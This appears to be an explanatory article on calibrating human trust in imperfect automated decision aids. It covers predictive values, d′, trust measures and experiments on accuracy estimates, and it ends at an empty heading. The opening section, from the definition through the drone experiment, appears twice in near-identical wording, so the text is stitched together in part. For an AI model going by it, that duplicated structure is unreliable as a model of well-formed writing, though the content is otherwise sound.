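# Calibration of human trust in imperfect automated decision aids

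## What it means to trust an imperfect aid the right amount

An automated decision aid gives a person a cue, classification or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Examples include collision warnings in cars, programs that mark suspicious areas on medical scans, and AI assistants that answer questions. Nearly all of these aids make mistakes, so users form some idea of how often they are right. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have spent decades measuring how accurate that idea is. They use the term *trust calibration* for the match between what a person believes about an aid, or how far the person trusts it, and what the aid can do.

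Suppose a program checks X-ray images of parcels for contraband. It sounds an alarm or stays silent, and a customs officer then decides whether to open the parcel. The program is right about 90 per cent of the time. From that figure alone, the officer can't work out how likely an alarm is to be correct, how likely a parcel is to be safe when the program stays silent, or whether the program is wrong about the parcel now on the belt. Even an officer who knows the figure may act as if it were much higher or lower.

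### Belief, attitude and behaviour

The officer's *judged accuracy* is a numerical estimate of how often the program is right, or of the chance that its next output will be right. It should be compared with the program's *reliability*, or true accuracy, which is the share of its outputs that are correct over a stated set of cases.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the review from which most later work takes its definition, describes *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, judged accuracy is a belief and trust is an attitude. *Dependence* is the resulting behaviour,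 the extent to which the officer's decisions follow the aid. Lee and See call this reliance, but many experimenters now use that word only for acting on an aid's silence, and use *compliance* for acting on its alarms.

Belief, attitude and behaviour are only loosely linked. Lee and See note that operators can trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people use an aid. Our officer might think the program is right nine times in ten, resent it because it let a pistol through last month, and still follow it all afternoon because the queue is long. A low trust rating from this officer would be honest but would poorly predict the afternoon's behaviour.

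People can rely on automation too much or too little. The usual terms for these errors, *misuse* and *disuse*, come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

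So more trust is not always better. An officer who trusted the parcel program completely would let through every piece of contraband it missed. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that some researchers still aim for maximum trust whatever the technology.

### One aid, several accuracies

To describe what an imperfect detector can do, researchers mostly use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well a person or machine separates signals from background noise. Suppose that 10 per cent of parcels hold contraband, that the program sounds an alarm for 85 per cent of those, and that it also sounds an alarm for 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Over 1,000 parcels the counts are:

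| | Contraband (100 parcels) | No contraband (900 parcels) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 85 hits | 90 false alarms |
| Silence | 15 misses | 810 correct rejections |

The program is right on 85 + 810 = 895 parcels, which is the "about 90 per cent" above. When it sounds an alarm, it is right only 85 times out of 175, or 49 per cent. When it stays silent, it is right 810 times out of 825, or 98 per cent. It catches 85 per cent of the contraband. Each of these percentages correctly answers "How accurate is it?", but the officer at the belt mainly needs the 49 and the 98, because the officer knows whether the alarm has sounded but not whether the parcel holds contraband. Statisticians call these two figures the positive and negative predictive values.

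Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how much to trust an aid. A broken device that never sounded an alarm would be right on 900 of the 1,000 parcels, slightly more than the working program.

The predictive values also depend on how common signals are. In the next table, the hit rate stays at 85 per cent and the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent, and only the share of parcels that hold contraband changes.

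| Parcels with contraband | Overall accuracy | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 89% | 86% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 49% | 98% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 99.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but an alarm goes from almost certainly correct to almost always false. A statement of reliability therefore needs to specify the set of cases it covers.

Two further quantities describe the detector itself. Imagine that the program gives each parcel a suspicion score. Parcels with contraband score higher on average, but the two spreads of scores overlap. *D-prime* (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, on the assumption that both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide:

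d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the parcel program the result is 1.04 − (−1.28) = 2.32; a detector that guessed would score zero. Somebody has to choose the *cutoff*, the score above which the alarm sounds. With d′ still at 2.32, a lower cutoff could give 95 per cent hits and 25 per cent false alarms. Overall accuracy would be 77 per cent, and 30 per cent of alarms would be right. A higher cutoff could give 64 per cent hits and 2.5 per cent false alarms. Overall accuracy would be 94 per cent, and 74 per cent of alarms would be right. The higher cutoff improves both of these figures but misses 36 of every 100 parcels that hold contraband, so it may be the worse choice if a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

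In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2015) uses this arithmetic to explain why developers and operators of security equipment often disagree. An imaginary cargo screener sounds an alarm for 90 of 100 threats and for only 5 per cent of 10,000 harmless items. Developers look at those two rates and see an excellent machine, but operators get 590 alarms, of which only 90 (15 per cent) are right, and they may start to ignore the machine or turn it off. Cazares suggests using the screener only to select items for a second, better one. About 15 per cent of the items reaching the second machine are then threats, instead of 1 per cent, and in the worked example 78 per cent of its alarms are right.

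Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out that because collisions are so rare, most warnings will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. Parasuraman and Riley thought that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rarely the event occurs, and that this was a common cause of disuse.

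Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested whether it matters which of the correct figures people hear about an aid. Sixty university students each used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for people in the drones' photographs, with help from an imperfect threat detector. Only one of the two displays was visible at a time, so checking the photographs lost them points on the steering task. Each student used a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and a better one (d′ of 3), for 50 trials each. One group learned the detectors' overall accuracy, which was 74 per cent for the weaker and 90 per cent for the better. Another learned the predictive values. For the weaker detector, 54 per cent of alarms and 92 per cent of silences were right. The third group learned the hit and correct-rejection rates, which were 87 and 69 per cent for the weaker detector.

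Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, but behaviour did. When the weaker detector was silent, students who knew the predictive values left the photographs unchecked 84 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who knew the overall accuracy and 38 per cent for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. Silence was right 92 per cent of the time for every group. Du and colleagues' explanation is that a hit rate helps only someone who can combine it with the frequency of threats, which the students were not told and which people find hard to factor in anyway. Responses to alarms did not differ reliably, perhaps because some students found the steering task boring and preferred to look at the photographs. I would not rely heavily on one laboratory task with students, but in this one they depended on the same detector to very different degrees while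 rating their trust in it much the same.

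## What it means to trust an imperfect aid the right amount

An automated decision aid gives a person a cue, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include collision warnings in cars, programs that mark suspicious areas on medical scans, and AI assistants that answer questions. Nearly all of these aids make mistakes, so their users form some idea of how often the aids are right. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have spent decades measuring how accurate that idea is. *Trust calibration* is their term for the match between a person's beliefs about an aid, or trust in it, and what the aid can do.

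A hypothetical program checks X-ray images of parcels for contraband. For each parcel it either sounds an alarm or stays silent, and a customs officer decides whether to open the parcel. The program is correct for about 90 per cent of parcels. From that figure alone, the officer can't tell how seriously to take an alarm, how safe a parcel is when the program stays silent, or whether the program is wrong about the parcel now on the belt. The officer may also know the figure and still act as if it were much higher or lower.

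### Belief, attitude and behaviour

The officer's *judged accuracy* is a numerical estimate of how often the program is right, or of the chance that its next output will be right. The benchmark for this estimate is the program's *reliability*, or true accuracy, which is the share of its outputs that are correct over a stated set of cases.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), the review from which most later work takes its definition, Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, judged accuracy is a belief, trust is an attitude, and *dependence*, the extent to which the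 officer's decisions follow the aid, is a behaviour. Lee and See call this behaviour *reliance*, but many experimenters now keep that word for acting on the absence of an alarm and use *compliance* for acting on an alarm.

Belief, attitude and behaviour are only loosely linked. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. The customs officer might think the program is right nine times in ten, resent it because it let a pistol through last month, and still follow it all afternoon because the queue is long. This officer could honestly report low trust in the program, but that rating would be a poor predictor of how much the officer relied on it that afternoon.

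The usual names for the two ways people misjudge how much to use automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. Lee and See's example is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers, which put the potential benefits at risk.

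So more trust is not always better. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust regardless of the technology. An officer who trusted the parcel program completely would let through every piece of contraband it missed.

### One aid, several accuracies

To describe what an imperfect detector can do, researchers mostly use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well a person or machine separates signals from background noise. Suppose that 10 per cent of parcels hold contraband, that the program sounds an alarm for 85 per cent of those, and that it also sounds an alarm for 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Over 1,000 parcels the counts are:

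| | Contraband (100 parcels) | No contraband (900 parcels) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 85 hits | 90 false alarms |
| Silence | 15 misses | 810 correct rejections |

The program is right on 85 + 810 = 895 parcels, which is the "about 90 per cent" above. But it is right only 85 times out of 175 (49 per cent) when it sounds an alarm, and 810 times out of 825 (98 per cent) when it stays silent. It catches 85 per cent of the contraband. Each of these figures is a correct answer to "How accurate is it?" The officer at the belt mainly needs the 49 and 98 per cent figures, which statisticians call the positive and negative predictive values, because the officer can hear whether the alarm has sounded but cannot see whether the parcel holds contraband.

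Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how much to trust an aid. A broken program that never sounded an alarm would be right on 900 of the 1,000 parcels, slightly more than the working one.

The predictive values also depend on how common signals are. In the next table, the hit rate stays at 85 per cent and the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent, and only the share of parcels that hold contraband changes.

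| Parcels with contraband | Overall accuracy | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 89% | 86% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 49% | 98% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 99.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but an alarm that was strong evidence becomes almost certainly false. A statement of an aid's reliability therefore needs to specify which set of cases it covers.

Two further quantities describe the detector itself. Imagine that the program gives each parcel a suspicion score. Parcels with contraband score higher on average, but the two spreads of scores overlap. *D-prime* (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, on the assumption that both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide:

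d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the parcel program, d′ is 1.04 − (−1.28) = 2.32; random guessing would give zero. Someone also has to choose the *cutoff*, the score above which the alarm sounds. With the same d′, a lower cutoff could give 95 per cent hits and 25 per cent false alarms. Overall accuracy would then be 77 per cent, and 30 per cent of alarms would be right. A higher cutoff could give 64 per cent hits and 2.5 per cent false alarms, raising overall accuracy to 94 per cent and the share of alarms that are right to 74 per cent. The higher cutoff is better on both of these measures but misses 36 of every 100 parcels that hold contraband, so it may be the worse choice if a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

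Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, argues that developers and operators of security equipment often disagree about it because they look at different numbers. In an imaginary example, a cargo screener sounds an alarm for 90 of 100 threats and for only 5 per cent of 10,000 harmless items. Developers look at those two rates and judge the machine excellent. Operators get 590 alarms, of which only 15 per cent are right, and they may start to ignore the machine or turn it off. Cazares suggests using such a screener only to decide which items go on to a second, better one. Threats then make up about 15 per cent of the items the second machine checks, instead of 1 per cent, and 78 per cent of its alarms are right.

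Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will be real, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. Parasuraman and Riley thought that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rarely the event occurs, and that this was a common cause of disuse.

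*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested whether it matters which accurate figures people are given about an aid. Sixty university students each steered a simulated swarm of drones with a joystick while looking for people in the drones' photographs, with help from an imperfect threat detector. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so they lost steering points when they checked the photographs. Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and 50 with a better one (d′ of 3). One group was told the detectors' overall accuracy, which was 74 and 90 per cent. Another was told the predictive values (for the weaker detector, 54 per cent of alarms and 92 per cent of silences were correct). The third was told the hit and correct-rejection rates, which were 87 and 69 per cent for the weaker detector.

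Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, but behaviour did. When the weaker detector was silent, students who knew the predictive values left the photographs unchecked 84 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who knew the overall accuracy and 38 per cent for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. Silence was equally trustworthy for every group. Du and colleagues argue that a hit rate helps only people who can combine it with the frequency of threats, which the students had not been told and which people find hard to factor in anyway. Responses to alarms did not differ reliably, perhaps because some students found steering boring and preferred to look at the photographs. One laboratory task with students is weak evidence for design rules, but it clearly shows people depending on the same detector to very different degrees while rating their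 trust in it much the same.

### Bias and slope of judged accuracy

In an invented example, people work with three aids whose true accuracies are 60, 75 and 90 per cent, and their average estimates are 62, 68 and 75 per cent. The *bias* of judged accuracy is the mean estimate minus the true value, so a positive bias means overestimation. Here it is +2 points for the weakest aid, −7 for the middle one and −15 for the best. The *slope* is the change in judged accuracy for each point of change in true accuracy. The estimates rise by 13 points while true accuracy rises by 30, so the slope is 0.43. It would be 1 if estimates rose point for point with true accuracy, and 0 if people gave every aid the same estimate.

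Bias and slope can vary independently. Someone who put the three aids at 50, 65 and 80 per cent would have a slope of exactly 1 and a bias of −10 for each aid. That person underestimates every aid but knows exactly how much better one is than another, which is enough to choose between them.

When the slope is shallow, whether a study finds overestimation or underestimation can depend on which aid it tests. A straight line fitted to the invented estimates crosses the true values at about 63 per cent. An experimenter who tested only the 60 per cent aid would report slight overestimation, and one who tested only the 90 per cent aid would report marked underestimation, even though the same people were making the same kind of judgement. Lee and See describe a related property of trust called *resolution*, which is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

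Their diagram of calibration plots trust against capability and marks the diagonal as the ideal. It illustrates the idea, but a rating of 5 on a seven-point trust scale has no corresponding true value to subtract from it. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers on automated driving more often assess calibration than measure it objectively. By contrast, people's estimates of an aid's accuracy are on the same scale as its actual accuracy, so bias and slope apply to those estimates rather than to trust ratings.

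Even then, the experimenter has to specify which kind of accuracy the question is about. Suppose the customs officer is thinking of alarms and puts the program's accuracy at "about half". An experimenter who compares this answer with the program's overall accuracy would record an underestimate of 40 points, even though the answer is almost exactly right for alarms.

### Knowing which outputs are wrong

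An officer with no bias at all may still be unable to catch a single error. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, draw this distinction for the confidence scores of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. They call the ability to do so discrimination. A model that lacks it may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. In their simulation of a model with well-calibrated confidence and a 25 per cent error rate, cutting the errors to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct ones.

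The same reasoning applies to a person's beliefs. An officer who gives every output a 90 per cent chance of being right has no reason to open one parcel rather than another. It helps to tell alarms from silences, since an alarm has a 49 per cent chance of being right and a silence has a 98 per cent chance. Learning that the program tends to mistake, say, densely packed electronics for contraband would help more. Lee and See call this quality of trust *specificity*, and they distinguish trust that varies with a system's separate functions from trust that varies with changes in its performance over time.

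Specific knowledge of an aid takes varied experience. Walker and colleagues argue that a driver's experience with an automated car should be measured by the number of different situations met, not by hours or kilometres. They describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Fifteen people read the system's manual and then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system came to leave out limitations they had read about but never met on the road. A driver whose trust was well calibrated for that route could therefore be badly calibrated on a different one.

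### Ways of measuring, and what they miss

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty measures researchers have used for trust in automation, including heart rate and brain activity. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from estimates of accuracy, rating scales and records of whether people follow the aid.

A major advantage of asking people to estimate an aid's accuracy is that their answers can be checked against its actual accuracy. But these estimates leave out how the person feels about the aid and what is at stake, and Kohn and colleagues caution against using them alone to measure trust. An estimate of average accuracy also doesn't show whether the person can tell the aid's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. An experimenter can measure that only by asking about outputs one at a time.

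Rating scales are meant to measure the attitude of trust directly. According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers most often write their own scale, often a single question about how much the person trusts the system, which makes results hard to compare across studies. The most popular published questionnaire, a 12-item checklist, is biased towards positive answers. Researchers must also either interrupt the task to ask or wait until the end and rely on people's memory. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that many questionnaires mix questions about attitudes with questions about intentions. Some also include questions about beliefs. On one scale for robots, people estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will behave in given ways, which is close to a measure of judged accuracy.

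Behaviour is what affects the patient or the passenger, and experimenters can record it without stopping the task. But trust is hard to infer from behaviour. People may follow an aid because they are overloaded, or ignore it because the risk is high. A yes-or-no choice also doesn't show how much someone trusts the aid, since somebody who barely trusts it and somebody who trusts it completely can both press "accept".

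A finer measure comes from tasks in which a person makes a numerical estimate, sees the aid's recommendation and then revises. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, set out the usual index, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

A is the first estimate, R the recommendation and B the revised estimate. Someone who starts at 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and moves to 46 has given the advice a weight of 6/20, or 0.3, which is also the typical average across such studies, many of which used human advisers. The average can mislead, because a person who ignored the advice on 70 per cent of trials and adopted it outright on the other 30 per cent would also average 0.3 without ever compromising. Soll and Larrick, whose work Love and colleagues discuss, found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. The index is undefined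 when the first estimate equals the recommendation, because the denominator, R − A, is zero. It also reflects people's confidence in themselves, so an expert who gives a good aid little weight may have judged the aid correctly and simply know more.

These measures disagree in practice. Love and colleagues cite work by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability diverged from their use of it. Underuse of an aid therefore doesn't show that people underestimate its reliability, and a high estimate doesn't guarantee that they will follow its advice.

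### An apparent conflict

In experiments where people make many decisions with the help of an alarm or classifier, and learn after each decision whether it was right, they often underestimate the aid's accuracy. Research on language models often finds the opposite. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice questions were to be correct, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

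Feedback is an obvious possible explanation for the disagreement between the two groups of studies. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, describe a common pattern in which people assume that a machine is perfect until they see it fail, after which their trust drops and is hard to restore in full. Feedback after every trial exposes each failure, whereas somebody reading a chatbot's answer may never find out that it was wrong. But the studies also differ in other ways. In many of the feedback experiments, participants estimate an overall rate, while in the language-model studies they tend to judge single answers. The aids differ in true accuracy, which alone could reverse the sign of the bias if the slope is shallow. They also differ in the form of their output, which can be a red light or a fluent paragraph of explanation.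 Any of these differences could produce the disagreement, and some could do so even if people judged both kinds of aid in the same way.

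## Experiments in which people estimate an aid's accuracy

Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang's 2001 study of automated diagnostic aids is often cited for the finding that people underestimate the accuracy of imperfect automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites it, along with work by Chen and colleagues, and suggests that people expect automation to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. This explanation is harder to confirm than it seems, though many researchers find it natural.

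Most researchers asked people to estimate the aid's accuracy only after a block of many cases, which hides the effect of any single error. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked after every case in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* and in a companion paper of the same year.

### Estimates after every case

The participants were students at the University of Western Australia, who took the part of an operator watching ships. Each ship appeared as a white circle on a chart, and the students had a set of rules for assigning it to one of six classes, such as cargo vessel. A student first classified the ship alone and rated their confidence in that answer. The aid then recommended a class, and the student accepted or rejected it. A feedback screen showed the correct class, the student's answer and the aid's answer. On the same screen, the student answered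 the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" with a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) later reanalysed all three experiments from the two papers. The experiments used the following schedules.

| Experiment | Group | True accuracy of the aid |
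|---|---|---|
| First, 120 ships | High start | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| | Low start | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| Second, 160 ships | Constant | 75% throughout |
| | High start | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each |
| | Low start | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each |
| Third, 160 ships | Small, medium or large drop | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

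The experimenters did not warn the students that the aid's accuracy would change. They gave a figure only in the third experiment, where they told students at the start that the aid's past record indicated 90 per cent accuracy. In all, 260 students took part. Strickland and colleagues excluded 20 who seemed not to be trying, for instance because they left the slider at 50 more than half the time.

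On average, the estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy but never fully caught up with it. In the experiments with repeated switches and temporary drops, Hutchinson and colleagues found that estimates did not match the true accuracy even in the opening phase. They also found that students who had been through a period of low accuracy still gave lower estimates once the aid was accurate again. The most recent case also had a large effect, known as a recency effect: estimates were higher just after a correct recommendation and lower just after an error.

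Simple averaging would also produce a lasting effect of the aid's earlier errors, even if students held no grudge. In the third experiment, a student who counted every case correctly, weighted them all equally and did not know that the aid had changed would finish with an estimate of 85 per cent in the small-drop group, 80 in the medium-drop group and 75 in the large-drop group, although the aid had been right 90 per cent of the time for the last 80 ships. In the second experiment, the same method would give an estimate of 75 per cent after 40 ships at 55 per cent accuracy and then 40 at 95, which is 20 points below the aid's current accuracy.

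The recency effect shows that the students were not only tallying the aid's results, because one more result barely changes a long tally. After 36 correct recommendations out of 40, an error lowers the aid's overall accuracy from 90 per cent to 88. The students seem to have combined a slowly changing memory of the aid's record with a quick reaction to its latest result. The model that best fitted most of Strickland and colleagues' groups includes both.

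Whether the quick reaction was a mistake depends on what the students could have known. Someone who suspects that an aid has just got worse has good reason to react sharply to an error. The experimenters, however, had fixed the number of errors in each small set of ships. For the last 80 ships of the first experiment, the aid was right on exactly six out of every eight. If the errors fell in random order within a set, the chance that the next recommendation in the same set was right was 6/7, or 86 per cent, after an error and 5/7, or 71 per cent, after a correct recommendation. So the students lowered their estimates just when the true probability had gone up. They can't fairly be blamed for missing this, but it means that 75 per cent was not quite the right answer to a question about the next ship.

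Some lag is unavoidable because a handful of results carries little information about a rate. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines much smaller changes than the vessel experiments did. Its 60 participants worked with aids that started at 75 or 90 per cent accuracy and silently lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points, and the analysis tracks whether they had reported a change after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 cases. A person who reports a decline after seeing three or more errors in 20 cases would detect a drop from 90 to 85 per cent only 60 per cent of the time, and would report a decline 32 per cent of the time when the aid was still at 90 per cent. Even an attentive person would need more than 20 cases to tell the two rates apart reliably.

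Hutchinson and colleagues also recorded whether students took the aid's advice. Students sensibly accepted more of it when they rated the aid's accuracy above their confidence in their own classifications. After a period of low accuracy, though, their acceptance matched their estimates less closely.

### How far one error moves trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, also tracked trust ratings case by case. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, to make the pictures harder to remember. They were then shown 40 pairs of pictures. For each pair, they picked the one they thought they had seen before, read the aid's suggestion, picked again and learned whether their final answer was correct. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, this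 also told them whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which Yang and colleagues converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was right.

The table gives the average change in trust after each kind of case. In two other combinations, which hardly ever happened, people switched from a wrong answer against the aid's advice or from a right answer that the aid supported.

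| Person's first answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures changed people's trust more than successes did. Yang and colleagues connect this with earlier studies in which people gained trust slowly and lost it quickly, and add that the pattern holds even for an aid that fails in 12 of 40 cases.

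It is tempting to conclude that people overreact to failure, but an unbiased learner would show much the same asymmetry. Suppose a person holds an estimate *r* of the aid's accuracy and, after every case, moves it a fixed fraction *k* of the way towards the latest result, which counts as 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then:

rise after a success = k(1 − r)

fall after a failure = kr

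The fall is r/(1 − r) times as large as the rise. The two are equal for someone who thinks the aid is right half the time. For someone at 0.9, a failure lowers the estimate nine times as much as a success raises it, because there is more room below 0.9 than above it. Across Yang and colleagues' three groups, trust after the last case averaged about 71, and at 0.71 the ratio would be 2.4. The observed ratio, using plain averages of the figures in the table, is about 2.7. A trust rating is not a probability, so the comparison is loose, but it leaves much less of the difference to be explained by a special sensitivity to failure than the raw numbers suggest.

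The small changes added up to clear differences between the groups, though how clear depended on the measure. Trust after the last case averaged 57 for the 70 per cent aid, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid. On the 12-item questionnaire that the same people filled in afterwards, the averages were 51, 54 and 65. The gap between the two weaker aids was therefore 17 points after the last case but only 3 or 4 on the questionnaire.

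Trust also changed with factors unrelated to the aid's accuracy. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but by 3.7 if it was right, even though the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A correct suggestion also raised trust more when the person had first been wrong (+1.9) than when they had been right (+1.2). This difference makes sense if people were judging the aid's usefulness, because help is worth more to someone who needs it, but not if they were estimating its accuracy. A single question about trust can't separate judgements of usefulness from estimates of accuracy.

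### Which errors count most

An aid's errors should damage trust more on cases that the person finds easy, because the person can see that the answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. When the aid and the final answer were both wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person had first chosen correctly and by 4.2 points if not. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

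Giving extra weight to errors on easy cases can be reasonable, because a colleague who gets simple cases wrong will probably do worse on hard ones. But the inference works only if the same cases are hard for the aid and the person, which is often doubtful with automated aids. A program may misread a picture that any child could name and still do well on pictures that a specialist gets wrong. Someone who sees only the first kind of result will underestimate the program's accuracy.

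A false alarm interrupts people, whereas a miss produces no signal and may go unnoticed. If people judge an aid by the errors they notice, an aid that mostly misses will seem better than one that mostly gives false alarms, even when the two make equally many errors. This makes it hard to interpret older experiments in which the two kinds of error had different effects, because the cause could be the type of error or how noticeable it was.

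Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tried to separate the two explanations by making misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to give false alarms. Trust fell by similar amounts, but people acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and acted on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

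This behaviour is appropriate given the aids' predictive values. An alarm from an aid that rarely gives false ones deserves a quick response, and silence from an aid that sounds on weak evidence can usually be trusted. The participants seem to have understood this even though they rated their trust in the two aids about the same. Similarly, in Du and colleagues' drone experiment, people depended on the same detector in different ways while giving it similar ratings. General questions about trust or overall accuracy apparently fail to capture something that people know about an aid.

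Jackson and colleagues' result is about trust, and estimates of accuracy may behave differently. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines these estimates directly, varying how much people had used a decision support system and how noticeable its errors were. It treats the estimates' sensitivity and calibration as separate questions, which is roughly the distinction between slope and bias.

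### Do people underestimate aids because they expected perfection?

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues studied an aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers in photographs. They are usually cited as the source of the "perfect automation schema", the idea that people expect machines to be perfect.

A high starting expectation would, on its own, lead people to overestimate an aid's accuracy, not underestimate it. Someone who starts by expecting 100 per cent accuracy and learns gradually will overestimate the aid until their estimate falls to its true accuracy. They will underestimate it only if they lower their estimate by more than the aid's errors justify. The explanation therefore depends on the claim that disappointment makes users do this, and that claim needs evidence.

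These experiments provide little evidence that people expect an aid to be perfect and then overreact when it fails. Participants are unlikely to have literally expected perfection, because several of the experimenters told them not to. Yang and colleagues' participants knew that the aid was imperfect, and the students in the third vessel experiment were given an accuracy figure of 90 per cent before they began. Failures had more weight than successes in Yang and colleagues' data, but an unbiased learner would show roughly the same pattern. Estimates in the vessel experiments were generally slow to reach the aid's true accuracy, whereas disillusioned participants should have dropped their estimates below it.

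Estimates could also be too low for more ordinary reasons. The slider in the vessel experiments was set to 50 before every answer, so students who moved it too little would underestimate any good aid. Students who began with no idea how accurate the aid was and learned slowly would do the same. The scale also stops at 100, so random errors around a true value of 90 can fall much further below it than above it.

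People may also underestimate an aid because they mainly remember the cases where it disagreed with them, which are more noticeable because one of the two must be wrong. Suppose a person is right on 70 per cent of two-way choices and an aid on 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They would disagree in 34 of every 100 cases, and the aid would be right in 27 of those. Someone who judged the aid by the disagreements alone would put its accuracy at 79 per cent, an underestimate of 11 points, even without any prejudice against machines.

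These explanations differ most in their predictions for very poor aids. A person whose estimates are pulled towards 50 per cent should overestimate an aid that is right only 30 per cent of the time, while a person who has turned against the aid should put its accuracy below 30 per cent. Asking for an estimate before the first case, or starting the slider in different places for different people, could also help distinguish the explanations. Disappointed expectations may well contribute to underestimation, particularly among people who never heard that an aid makes mistakes, but the results described here can be explained without them.

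### Judging an aid without feedback

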